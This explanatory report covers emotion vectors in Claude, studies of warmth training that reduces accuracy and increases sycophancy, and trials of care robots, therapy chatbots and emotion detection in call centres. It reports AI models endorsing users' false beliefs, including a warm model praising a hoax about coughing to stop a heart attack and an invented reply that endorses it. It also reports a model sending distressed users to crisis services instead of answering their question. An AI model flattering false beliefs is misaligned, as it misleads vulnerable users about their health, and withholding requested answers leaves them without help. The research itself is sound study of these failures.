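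### Emotion vectors inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion vectors inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processed a message and began to answer. An emotion vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it.

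To find these vectors, the team listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that emotion. The stories could not name the emotion or use a direct synonym, so they had to convey it through behaviour, speech and circumstances. The team then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over all its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left the activity distinctive to that emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

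The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great because a painkiller had worked, and asked for help getting more. When the team raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded cheerful.

The model separately represents the emotions of the two speakers in a conversation. The team generated dialogues in which the speakers felt different things, and found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other person. The two sets are nearly at right angles, so one can infer almost nothing about activity along one from activity along the other. The same directions appeared when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. This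 would let the model represent the carer's shame while preparing a calm answer, without confusing the two.

The "loving" vector was active just before Claude's reply to all twelve prompts written to suggest different emotions, including prompts about a dog's death, an eviction notice, a baby's first steps and a break-in. In another test, with eight prompts, the vector was always more active at the start of Claude's turn than at the end of the user's message, even when the user complained that Claude's last answer had been useless. The activity of emotion vectors at the start of Claude's turn also correlated more strongly with the tone of the reply (0.87) than their activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). Much of the reply's emotional tone is therefore probably set before the reply begins.

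Pretraining seems to supply much of what produces a caring reply. Researchers compared Claude before and after post-training, using a message from someone who had stopped seeing most people and preferred talking to the AI. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions. The earlier version expressed concern but also wrote of being honoured by the user's trust and of keeping up their "special connection". The post-trained version called the isolation a warning sign. Across a wider set of prompts, post-training made vectors such as "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active.

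Activity that accompanies a kind reply may not help produce it. To test whether it does, the researchers used a technique called steering, in which they added a vector to the model's activity or subtracted it, and compared the replies. Strengthening the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while weakening it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. Training a model to sound warmer can also make it more sycophantic, according to research that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite.

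One test message came from someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. It also recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. When the team strengthened the "loving" vector, Claude treated the predictions as a gift and encouraged the user to paint hope and healing instead. When they weakened the vector, Claude rejected the belief more bluntly and asked for proof.

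This is good evidence that the "loving" vector can change what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence about how much the vector contributes to an ordinary reply, because the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened the vector. They did find it active in the most sycophantic parts of some unsteered replies, though Claude was rarely badly sycophantic without steering. They studied only one model, and others may work differently.

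Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave open whether Claude feels love or anything else. Each vector represents the concept of an emotion regardless of who has it, so the same vector can respond to a character in a story, the user or Claude. The vectors also mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the team found no such lasting state in Claude, though their methods could have missed one. It is also unclear whether any of this could amount to concern for the user. Strengthening the "loving" vector made the reply to the frightened painter more affectionate, but it also removed the suggestion to get help with the anxiety.

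## Does training a model to sound warm make it less truthful?

Strengthening the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic, but developers don't normally change a chatbot's manner by altering its internal activity. They use warmth training, a kind of post-training that makes a model's replies friendlier and more validating. If this also makes the replies less accurate, the people who most want a kind answer may get the worst information. In the best-known experiment on the question, warmth-trained models were clearly less accurate. A later experiment casts doubt on how much of that loss comes from warmth.

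### Five models trained on friendlier answers

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 donated conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer. They told it to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with reassurance, validation and words like "we", but to leave the facts unchanged. The prompt appears in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The team checked a sample of 50 rewrites by hand.

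They then fine-tuned five models, which means they continued each model's training on the small set of new replies. The models were Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, which all date from 2024 and are far behind today's best. After two passes through the examples, the models' replies scored much higher on an automatic measure of warmth, and human raters also found them warmer.

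Each original model and its warm version wrote answers in their own words to questions from four sets. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the team reworded as if the user were asking about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the question set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, after adjusting for differences between models and question sets. In one error, the warm GPT-4o was asked which war had the most casualties among those the United States stayed out of. It named the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

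The team also put personal remarks before the same questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Across all emotional remarks, the gap between warm and original models widened to 8.87 points, and with sadness it reached 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. Every model made more mistakes in this version, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

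These averages hide large differences between models. The earlier version of the study reports how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training:

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 |

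The last column leaves out messages that also contained a personal remark, so its average is lower than 11. The extra loss of accuracy from sadness comes entirely from Qwen and the two Llamas. Mistral-Small and GPT-4o lost less accuracy when the user was sad. The result for false beliefs looks more general, since all five models lost at least four points.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at answering questions by reducing its general ability, whether or not it is trained to sound warm. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training hadn't removed their safeguards.

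The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, which left less room for a correct answer. Warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points after the team adjusted for length.

The most informative control was "cold" fine-tuning. The team used GPT-4o to remove the warmth from the rewritten replies, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the direct, neutral text. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that training on these conversations doesn't by itself cause the warm models' extra errors. It isn't conclusive, because directness may help a model answer correctly, which could hide some harm from the training.

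In the last control, the team prompted the models to be warm without training them further, to test whether the trade-off appears only after fine-tuning. It also appeared with prompting, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. In the 2025 version, the warm prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on questions alone and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, but it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on questions alone by 4.4 points.

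It is hard to say how far these findings apply to commercial chatbots. Large companies use more elaborate post-training than the study did, and users may not often combine a sad confession with a factual question. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge both points but expect many developers of companion apps to rely on simple fine-tuning like theirs.

### Warmth or the training data?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) think the training data is the main cause of the decline. The ChatGPT conversations are often long and casual, while the test questions are short and factual, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. Training on those conversations may make a model worse at answering short factual questions, whatever the tone of the replies. Measuring this effect would require training a model on the original replies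 instead of the rewritten ones, which Ibrahim's team hadn't done.

Shi's team assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on different versions of them. One version kept the original replies and another used warm rewrites. The team tested the trained models on 11 benchmarks.

Neutral training lowered accuracy about as much as warm training did. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the three models lost an average of 6.3 points after neutral training and 5.9 after warm training. The DeepSeek model lost 14 points on TriviaQA with the neutral replies but only 5 with the warm ones. Warm training also led to better results than neutral training on MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure sticks to what it otherwise treats as true.

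This seriously challenges the claim that warmth explains the whole loss. But Shi's tests were probably less able to detect the harm Ibrahim's team found. Shi used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and a friendly manner has little chance to distort a one-letter answer. The warm models in the Nature study also did well on multiple-choice questions, and made their extra mistakes when they answered in their own words.

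The two teams also tested sycophancy differently. Ibrahim's users stated factual errors, while Shi's expressed opinions about philosophy, politics and language research. Before any fine-tuning, Shi's three models sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly have made them more agreeable.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth can make models less accurate. They gave models the warm prompt from the earlier research without training them, so there was no shift in training data. GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, and Llama-8B's score on MedQA fell from 55.0% to 42.6%. Part of the TriviaQA drop may be due to wording, because the test requires an exact match. The same prompt raised Llama-8B's maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it organise its reasoning. The effect of warmth depends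 on the model and the task.

Shi's team also tried reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring the replies mainly for empathy. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's empathy score on counselling questions from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its scores for factual recall and belief honesty each fell by about 6 points, while its maths and TruthfulQA scores stayed the same and its MedQA score rose slightly. The result is only a weak warning against rewarding empathy without checking facts, because it comes from a single training run and wasn't compared with reinforcement learning for a neutral goal. By the standard that Shi's team apply to the Nature study, it can't show that empathy caused the decline.

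Ibrahim's finding about false beliefs holds up best against this challenge, because it appeared in all five models and Shi's team didn't repeat the test. The 7.43-point average is a less reliable measure of the effect of warmth alone, because some of it may come from the conversations used in training. Shi's team are right that such experiments need a neutral version, and that fine-tuning on ordinary chat can damage a model without making it warmer. But their evidence doesn't establish their stronger claim that warmth isn't the root cause.

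### Adapting the tone to the task

A model could save its warmth for people who need comfort. Shi's team tried this first with a prompt that asked for direct answers to factual questions and a brief acknowledgement of feelings in emotional conversations. GPT-4o-mini scored 74.6% on TriviaQA with this prompt, slightly better than its 73.2% with a plain one. However, its empathy score on counselling questions fell from 3.67 to 3.35. The prompt had told it not to add unnecessary warmth, and it seems to have followed this too literally.

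They then tried training, for which they collected 4,803 examples on subjects that the benchmarks cover and gave each subject a tone. Answers were direct for maths, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm for correcting users, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they made a second set with warm answers to all the same questions.

Uniform warmth lowered belief honesty in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. With the adapted tone, belief honesty fell by 6 and 8 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. Since both sets of models answered the same questions, this is some of the best evidence in the study that tone itself matters. However, all three models did slightly worse on MedQA with the adapted tone than with uniform warmth.

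Both sets did less damage overall than the ChatGPT conversations had. This may be weak evidence about the effect of tone, because many of the examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks used to test the models, so the models had already trained on similar material.

A bigger problem is that the tone depended on where an example came from, while a real message can call for more than one tone. A frightened person with a medical question needs an answer that is both professional and warm. Shi's team tested such mixtures by adding emotional sentences to factual questions. On medical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-8B, without any of their fine-tuning, fell from 43% to 29%. Accuracy was 42% when the emotional sentence came before the question and 17% when it came after. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering the question, so a distressed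 user can get a bad answer even when the model isn't agreeing with them.

Newer models can do better with the right instructions. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a particular answer. An LLM judge scored sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledged what the user had shared. For example, if someone has just been humiliated for saying the earth is flat, a good reply acknowledges the humiliation and still says the earth is round.

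With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, but seven of the eight rarely ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings. A prompt that put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1%, but it also raised the share of conversations in which the model handled feelings badly from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

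Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four models. Sycophancy fell by about half or more in each, to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and none of them handled feelings worse than before. The researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, and it left more sycophancy than the accuracy-first prompt did. Still, the results show that a model can become much less sycophantic without becoming cold.

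### A kind answer to a medical question

Suppose the carer writes, "I'm so low, and I'm frightened for Mum. She gets chest pains. I read that coughing hard can stop a heart attack, so I've told her to do that." The claim about coughing is a hoax. A summary of the Nature study, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), quotes a warm model's reply to a question about this claim: "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

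Here are three invented replies to the carer.

| Reply | Her fear | Her false belief |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a wonderful daughter, and it's great that you have a plan. Coughing can really help, so keep reminding her." | Offers comfort | Endorses it |
| "Coughing does not stop a heart attack. Call an ambulance for chest pain." | Ignores it | Corrects it |
| "Coughing won't stop a heart attack. If she has chest pain now, please call an ambulance straight away. It's frightening to face this on your own, and I can see why you wanted something you could do. Has a doctor seen her about these pains?" | Acknowledges it | Corrects it |

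Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule that separates the first reply from the third. A reply is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope, the reply shifts towards it, and this shift makes the reply less faithful to the evidence. Warmth alone is therefore not sycophantic. The first reply meets all three conditions, but the third validates the carer's wish to do something without endorsing the claim about coughing.

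The second reply is much better than the first, which could lead to her mother's death, although a rater who doesn't know the medical facts might well prefer the first. The third contains everything useful in the second and adds one warm sentence. That sentence comes after the advice to call an ambulance, because a frightened person may not read to the end.

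## What do care robots and support chatbots do for patients and carers?

A patient might get a robotic seal to stroke, and the exhausted daughter who cares for her might get a chatbot to talk to. Researchers have tested both on patients and carers, and many results are encouraging. But people may feel better after using a machine for reasons unrelated to its caring manner. It may have given them something to do or taught them a useful exercise, or they may have been about to feel better anyway. How much we can learn from a trial therefore depends largely on what the comparison group received.

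### A robotic seal, switched on and off

Paro is a furry robot modelled on a baby harp seal, and it weighs about as much as a newborn baby. A Japanese government institute designed it to offer some of the benefits of therapy with animals. Its sensors register touch and sound, and it responds by moving its flippers, blinking and making seal-like noises. It can learn a name, and it displays simple states such as happiness or sleepiness. It doesn't infer why someone is upset. Care staff usually bring it to residents and take it away, so they can step in if it upsets anyone.

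*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative trial, which involved 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes got the robotic seal Paro, others got the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the rest carried on as usual. Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks. The researchers worked mainly at universities and had public funding.

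The table shows the effect sizes after ten weeks. Each is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. An effect size of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A dash means there was no statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Paro vs disabled seal | Paro vs usual care | Disabled seal vs usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
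| Talking to or about it | 0.29 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| More pleasure | – | 0.20 | – |
| Less time with a neutral expression | – | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less agitation on video | – | 0.12 | – |
| Less agitation, as rated by staff | – | – | – |

Residents paid more attention to the working robot, but it didn't make them measurably happier or calmer than the disabled one did. In week five they showed slightly more anger with the working robot, though that difference had faded by week ten. Much of the small benefit over usual care may therefore come from having something soft to hold. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* (Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues, 2023), a review of 39 reports that compared care robots with something else, includes two much smaller studies that also suggest this. In one, a robotic cat did no better than a plush toy, and in the other, a robotic dog did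 no better than a toy dog.

The review found good evidence that Paro can improve mood and reduce agitation in some people. Results were generally better in group sessions, when a member of staff took part, and in people with milder dementia. One study found that people with severe dementia wandered more when they used it. Whether Paro would suit the carer's mother probably depends on how advanced her dementia is and who sits with her.

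*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using Paro more often helps more. For a month, some of the six Japanese group homes in the trial, which had 85 participating residents, put Paro in the day room for an hour once a week, and others three times a week. Residents' symptoms improved by about 2 points more on a 36-point scale in the homes that used Paro three times a week, but this difference could have been due to chance. Staff's ratings of how much those symptoms burdened them improved by 3.3 points more on a 60-point scale, a statistically significant difference.

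This is fairly weak evidence. The trial had no group without Paro, and the pandemic ended it early. The reported burden was also much heavier in the once-a-week homes at the start. The care workers who supplied the ratings presumably knew how often the robot came. Paro's developer is a co-author, although according to the paper he had no part in collecting or analysing the data.

### Companions that start the conversation

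ElliQ is a tabletop device for older people who live alone. It has a touchscreen and a lamp-like head that turns and lights up. Unlike most voice assistants, it starts conversations. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report about ElliQ's use in New York, describes how the device detects a person entering the room in the morning, greets them and asks how they slept. It also stores personal details, which are all it needs to follow up on a problem as a concerned friend would. Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old user, says that if she mentions a sore back, ElliQ asks about it later.

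The device also suggests activities, reminds people to take medicine and connects them with relatives, who can then step in. How it chooses its suggestions isn't public. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, gave it the personality of a "caring granddaughter", according to i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness*. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that some users found it annoying when ElliQ spoke first, and that people in other studies found such robots intrusive or patronising.

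New York State's Office for the Aging has given ElliQ to more than 900 people. They use it 41 times a day on average, and 88% say it has improved their daily lives. Fortune (2023) reported that 95% of users in the programme felt less lonely. That figure counts any improvement, however slight, so it doesn't measure how much loneliness fell.

Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* (2023) reports a similar figure from a survey. The company sent it to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it. Of those, 95.9% counted as less lonely, which is about 166 people, or 60% of everyone who received the survey. The paper on companion robots gives 80% for what appears to be the same survey, so the result may also depend on how one counts the answers. The survey had no comparison group and excluded people who had given up on ElliQ within a month.

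In The Robot Report, the researcher Elizabeth Broadbent says the next step should be a randomised trial in which half the participants get ElliQ and half get something else. Veeva's trial register describes a trial comparing ElliQ with a waiting list, and MedPath lists it as completed. Press reports in 2026 still rely on what users say about the device, including a company figure that 97% feel less lonely.

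Hyodol is a soft Korean doll that looks and talks like a grandchild. It responds to touch and speech, reminds its owner about meals and medicine, and can alert a care worker if it detects no movement for a long time. Local governments give it to older people who live alone. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that sorted Hyodol users into three groups by how they engaged with the doll. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups, but not by a statistically significant amount.

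The same review describes a more promising two-month study of another care robot, involving 60 older people living alone. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among the 30 who used the robot than among the 30 who did not. But *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, found only four studies of robots, one of them a case study.

### Therapy chatbots, from scripts to language models

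Woebot, launched in 2017, worked from text alone. It asked users how they felt and used their answers to choose its next lines from a script. People had written the whole script, including the sympathetic replies. Woebot taught exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and question unhelpful thoughts. No therapist followed the conversations, so a user in crisis had to contact a helpline.

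Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile tested the chatbot Woebot in 2017 on 70 people aged 18 to 28 who reported symptoms of depression or anxiety. Half used Woebot for two weeks, while the others received an e-book about depression in students. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of 0.44, while anxiety fell about equally in both groups. Darcy had founded the company behind Woebot. The company closed the app in June 2025, which Darcy blamed largely on the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US regulator.

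Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, uses a language model to write each reply. The team trained the model on conversations they wrote as examples of good CBT. A separate program checked users' messages for signs of a crisis. Staff monitored the conversations during the trial and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to a chatbot supervised by staff.

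Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot Therabot in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The people who built Therabot also ran the trial. For four weeks, 106 participants used the chatbot and 104 stayed on a waiting list. The average depression score fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list, so only about 3.5 points of the improvement can be credited to the chatbot. Effect sizes at four and eight weeks were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about weight and eating.

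These effects are large, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on the list know they aren't getting help yet and people given a new chatbot may expect to improve. Therabot's larger effects also don't show that it works better than Woebot, because Therabot's trial lasted longer, had different participants and compared the chatbot with no treatment instead of a book.

In a trial in Ukraine, Liubov Spytska (2025) assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders either to a chatbot called Friend or to an hour with a psychologist three times a week. After eight weeks, anxiety had fallen by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the psychologist, depending on the questionnaire. The chatbot seems to have helped, but clearly less than the psychologist. However, few health services could offer anyone three hours of therapy a week.

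A review cited in *Words are not enough* (Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots reduced depression and distress but did not consistently reduce anxiety or improve general well-being.

### Is it the caring wording that helps?

None of these trials can show that a chatbot's sympathetic wording made people feel better. Besides sounding friendly, Woebot differed from the book by asking questions, checking in every day and teaching one exercise at a time. Therabot's users got all of this, with replies that fitted their situation, while people on the waiting list got nothing. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a therapist, but the bond could be a result of feeling better as well as a cause.

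To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to give two groups the same exercises and number of messages, and make only one version sound caring. Researchers did something similar in the Paro trial by turning off the seal's responses, and most of the benefit remained.

One small experiment did find that a chatbot's wording mattered. Mauro de Gennaro, Eva Krumhuber and Gale Lucas (2020) put people through a staged social media exercise in which the others ignored them. The participants then talked to a chatbot that either responded with sympathy or merely acknowledged their answers. Those who received sympathy were in a better mood. This is reasonable evidence that kind words can comfort someone for a few minutes after a mild upset, but the experiment didn't test whether they would affect depression over several weeks.

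### Support for the person who cares

Carers have had much less attention than patients. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy* (Yuwen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes COCO, a chatbot for people looking after a child with a long-term illness. After introductions, COCO asks about one problem, such as lack of sleep, then helps the carer set a goal and look for ways to reach it. If the carer says she can't sleep because she is worried about her child, COCO acknowledges how hard that is, then returns to a goal for tonight.

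The team enrolled 38 carers for a single session each. Their negative feelings fell sharply during the session, with an effect size of 1.03. The effect sizes were 0.70 for sadness, 0.68 for guilt and 0.49 for fatigue. Serenity rose less, at 0.40, and cheerfulness hardly changed. These effect sizes can't be compared with Therabot's because the study had no control group. They include any change that would also have happened after an hour spent talking to a friend or reading a magazine. The developers ran the test themselves, and nobody checked whether the improvement lasted.

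The replies also came from members of the team working behind the scenes, not from a chatbot. This is a common way to try out a design before building it. One carer said it had been a relief to share her experience, adding, "Even just having someone listen," but her listener was a person. The study gives some support to the structured conversation but very little evidence on whether a machine can deliver it.

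Yuwen's team later built a version that ran on GPT-4, but only three clinicians from the team tried it, playing the part of carers. It sometimes repeated what the "carer" had said instead of moving the conversation on. In the team's count of counselling techniques, questions made up 22% when people wrote the replies and 16% when GPT-4 did, while telling carers their feelings were normal rose from 6% to 14%. Real carers might have drawn out different replies, but the drop in questions fits the shortage that Gueorguieva's team found in other models.

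Vafafar and colleagues asked carers what they would want from a support chatbot. Ten carers and seven mental health professionals in the UK tried ChatGPT in groups, and nearly all then gave individual interviews. The carers looked after people who had dementia, had conditions such as autism, or were grieving. They liked being able to get help at any hour, but found many replies generic. One carer complained that the chatbot never checked, as a therapist would, whether its help had worked. Others wanted it to notice what they couldn't put into words. Participants also pointed out that someone in distress may not have the energy to reword a question until the answer improves.

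This study measured opinions, not changes in health. Most of the carers were under 31, and they used a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Newer models write better replies and can often remember earlier conversations, but a chatbot that only answers when someone types still won't follow up the next day.

### More company or fewer visits?

The case for these systems starts with a shortage of people to provide care. In Japan, 29% of the population is 65 or older, and Inoue and colleagues describe care homes that struggle to recruit and keep staff. In the United States, Yuwen and colleagues put the number of unpaid family carers at 63 million. Many of them need help when nobody is available. Spruill (2026), in *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs*, describes Heather Ruby, whose husband had cancer. She turned to ChatGPT in the middle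 of the night, named it Lloyd and says it saved her life. She had decided against counselling and support groups, so the chatbot didn't replace a therapist. She has since built an AI app for carers, so she has a commercial interest in promoting such tools.

A machine brought in to make up for a lack of human company could become a reason not to provide that company. A care home might send fewer staff to sit with residents who have a robot, and a daughter might ring less often if she knows that ElliQ is talking to her mother. In interviews in London and Osaka, described in the scoping review on loneliness, older people saw the appeal of a talking robot but feared that it would replace human contact. The neuroscientist Allison Sekuler, quoted in *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026), thinks AI can supplement human company but is not a perfect substitute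 for it.

Haltaufderheide and colleagues looked for but found no evidence that robots free staff from routine work and give them more time for people, as supporters often say they will. No study in their review showed that care workers had been able to hand over tasks, or that they had spent any time saved on other care. The robots may even create work, because Paro does better when a member of staff joins in. Inoue found that staff felt less burdened, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they had more time.

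The evidence on cost is also thin. The only study in the review to examine Paro's cost-effectiveness found that it might be better value than usual care, but that a plush toy was far better value than Paro. Another robot, iRobi, saved money overall, but its value came more from helping people with a chronic lung disease keep to their treatment after leaving hospital than from keeping them company.

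The opposite fear, that robots drive visitors away, is no better supported. The trials of Paro and ElliQ measured mood, agitation and loneliness, but didn't report how often relatives or staff visited. Researchers could easily test this by counting visits, phone calls and hours of staff contact for several months before and after a device arrives, and comparing the totals with those of people who don't have one. Until then, a care provider that wants to avoid replacing people could set a minimum number of human visits and not count time with the robot towards it.

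## Whose interests do emotional replies serve in customer service and companion apps?

A care home buys a robotic seal mainly for its residents, whereas a company installs emotion-detecting software in its call centre to improve its own results. Callers often benefit too, because an agent who solves a problem quickly pleases the caller and saves the company money. But the interests of company and caller can conflict, most clearly when the customer wants to leave.

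### From a caller's voice to an agent's screen

Researchers have worked on emotion in phone calls for over 25 years. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), which examines why people study emotion in speech, quotes a 2000 paper whose goal was a system that could decide, at a critical point in a call, whether to pass the caller to a human operator. The early call-screening studies it lists focused mainly on detecting anger.

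A current system typically separates the caller's voice from the agent's and scores each stretch of speech, or turn. The instructions can be simple. In *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of automated check-in calls to patients, researchers played a model one turn and asked it to choose between "frustrated" and "not frustrated" and explain its choice from the tone, pacing, pauses and pitch. In another version, the model had only a transcript. Some versions also included what the agent had just said, which can help because a curt "no" may be a plain answer or a protest.

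One loud word shouldn't set off an alarm, so a designer might average the scores over several turns. Suppose the software scores each turn from 0 (calm) to 1 (furious) and updates a running score:

new score = 0.6 × old score + 0.4 × latest turn

If a caller's first four turns score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the running score starts at 0.2, it rises to 0.32, 0.55 and 0.69 over the next three turns. With an alert set at 0.6, the agent gets no warning until the fourth turn, the second furious one. A lower threshold would trigger the alert sooner but cause more false alarms. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) argues that detecting emotion in a customer's text can do little to prevent escalation, presumably because the customer is already upset by then.

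After an alert, the software can prompt the agent to slow down or apologise, call in a supervisor, or transfer the caller. The right response depends on what the company is trying to improve. A company that wants shorter calls may push the agent to wrap up, while one that wants better survey scores may have the agent soothe the caller first. A company focused on sales could wait until the caller's mood improves and then suggest an upgrade.

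Agents may also ignore the alerts. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 workers at a power-grid call centre in China, where an AI assistant transcribed calls almost instantly and tagged customers' emotions. The workers valued the transcript, and one used it to follow a caller after a headset failed. But most ignored the emotion tags because they could easily hear how a customer felt. Another worker said the alerts were based on volume and often flagged normal speech as a bad attitude. The team had no logs showing how often the alerts were wrong.

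### Do customers want a sympathetic bot?

Many companies give their chatbots a name, a face and a friendly manner, which can backfire with angry customers. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a telecoms company's customers and its chatbot, whose avatar was a cartoon of a young woman. The study treated use of the bot's name as a sign that the customer saw it as more human. Among customers who used angry words, those who used the name more gave lower ratings, while among the rest, ratings did not vary with use of the name. This is fairly weak evidence, because people might use a bot's name sarcastically once it has let them down.

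The team's experiments are more convincing. In one, 201 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Half read a version with extra delays and time on hold, meant to make them angry. Everyone then dealt with either "Jamie", a bot that had a face and called itself "I", or "the Automated Customer Service Center". Angry customers gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of 5 and the plain system 2.58. In the neutral scenario, the difference was not significant. In a parallel experiment, sad customers rated Jamie higher, at 2.53 stars against 1.90.

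Crolic and colleagues explain that a human-like bot raises expectations, and that angry people are quicker to punish it when it fails to meet them. In further experiments, this penalty disappeared when the bot solved the problem or when people expected less of it from the start.

Jamie differed from the plain system in its name, face and use of "I", so these results don't show how people react to emotional language. Han, Yin and Zhang tested that directly in *Bots with Feelings* (2022). In one experiment, described in Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), 155 people sought help with a missing item from a person or a bot that used either neutral language or words such as "delighted". Cheerfulness improved people's ratings of human agents but not of bots. Among 88 people returning a textbook, a cheerful bot tended to please those who wanted a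 social relationship with the agent but annoyed those who just wanted to complete a transaction. These experiments were small, and according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings* they took place in 2019 and 2020, before today's chatbots.

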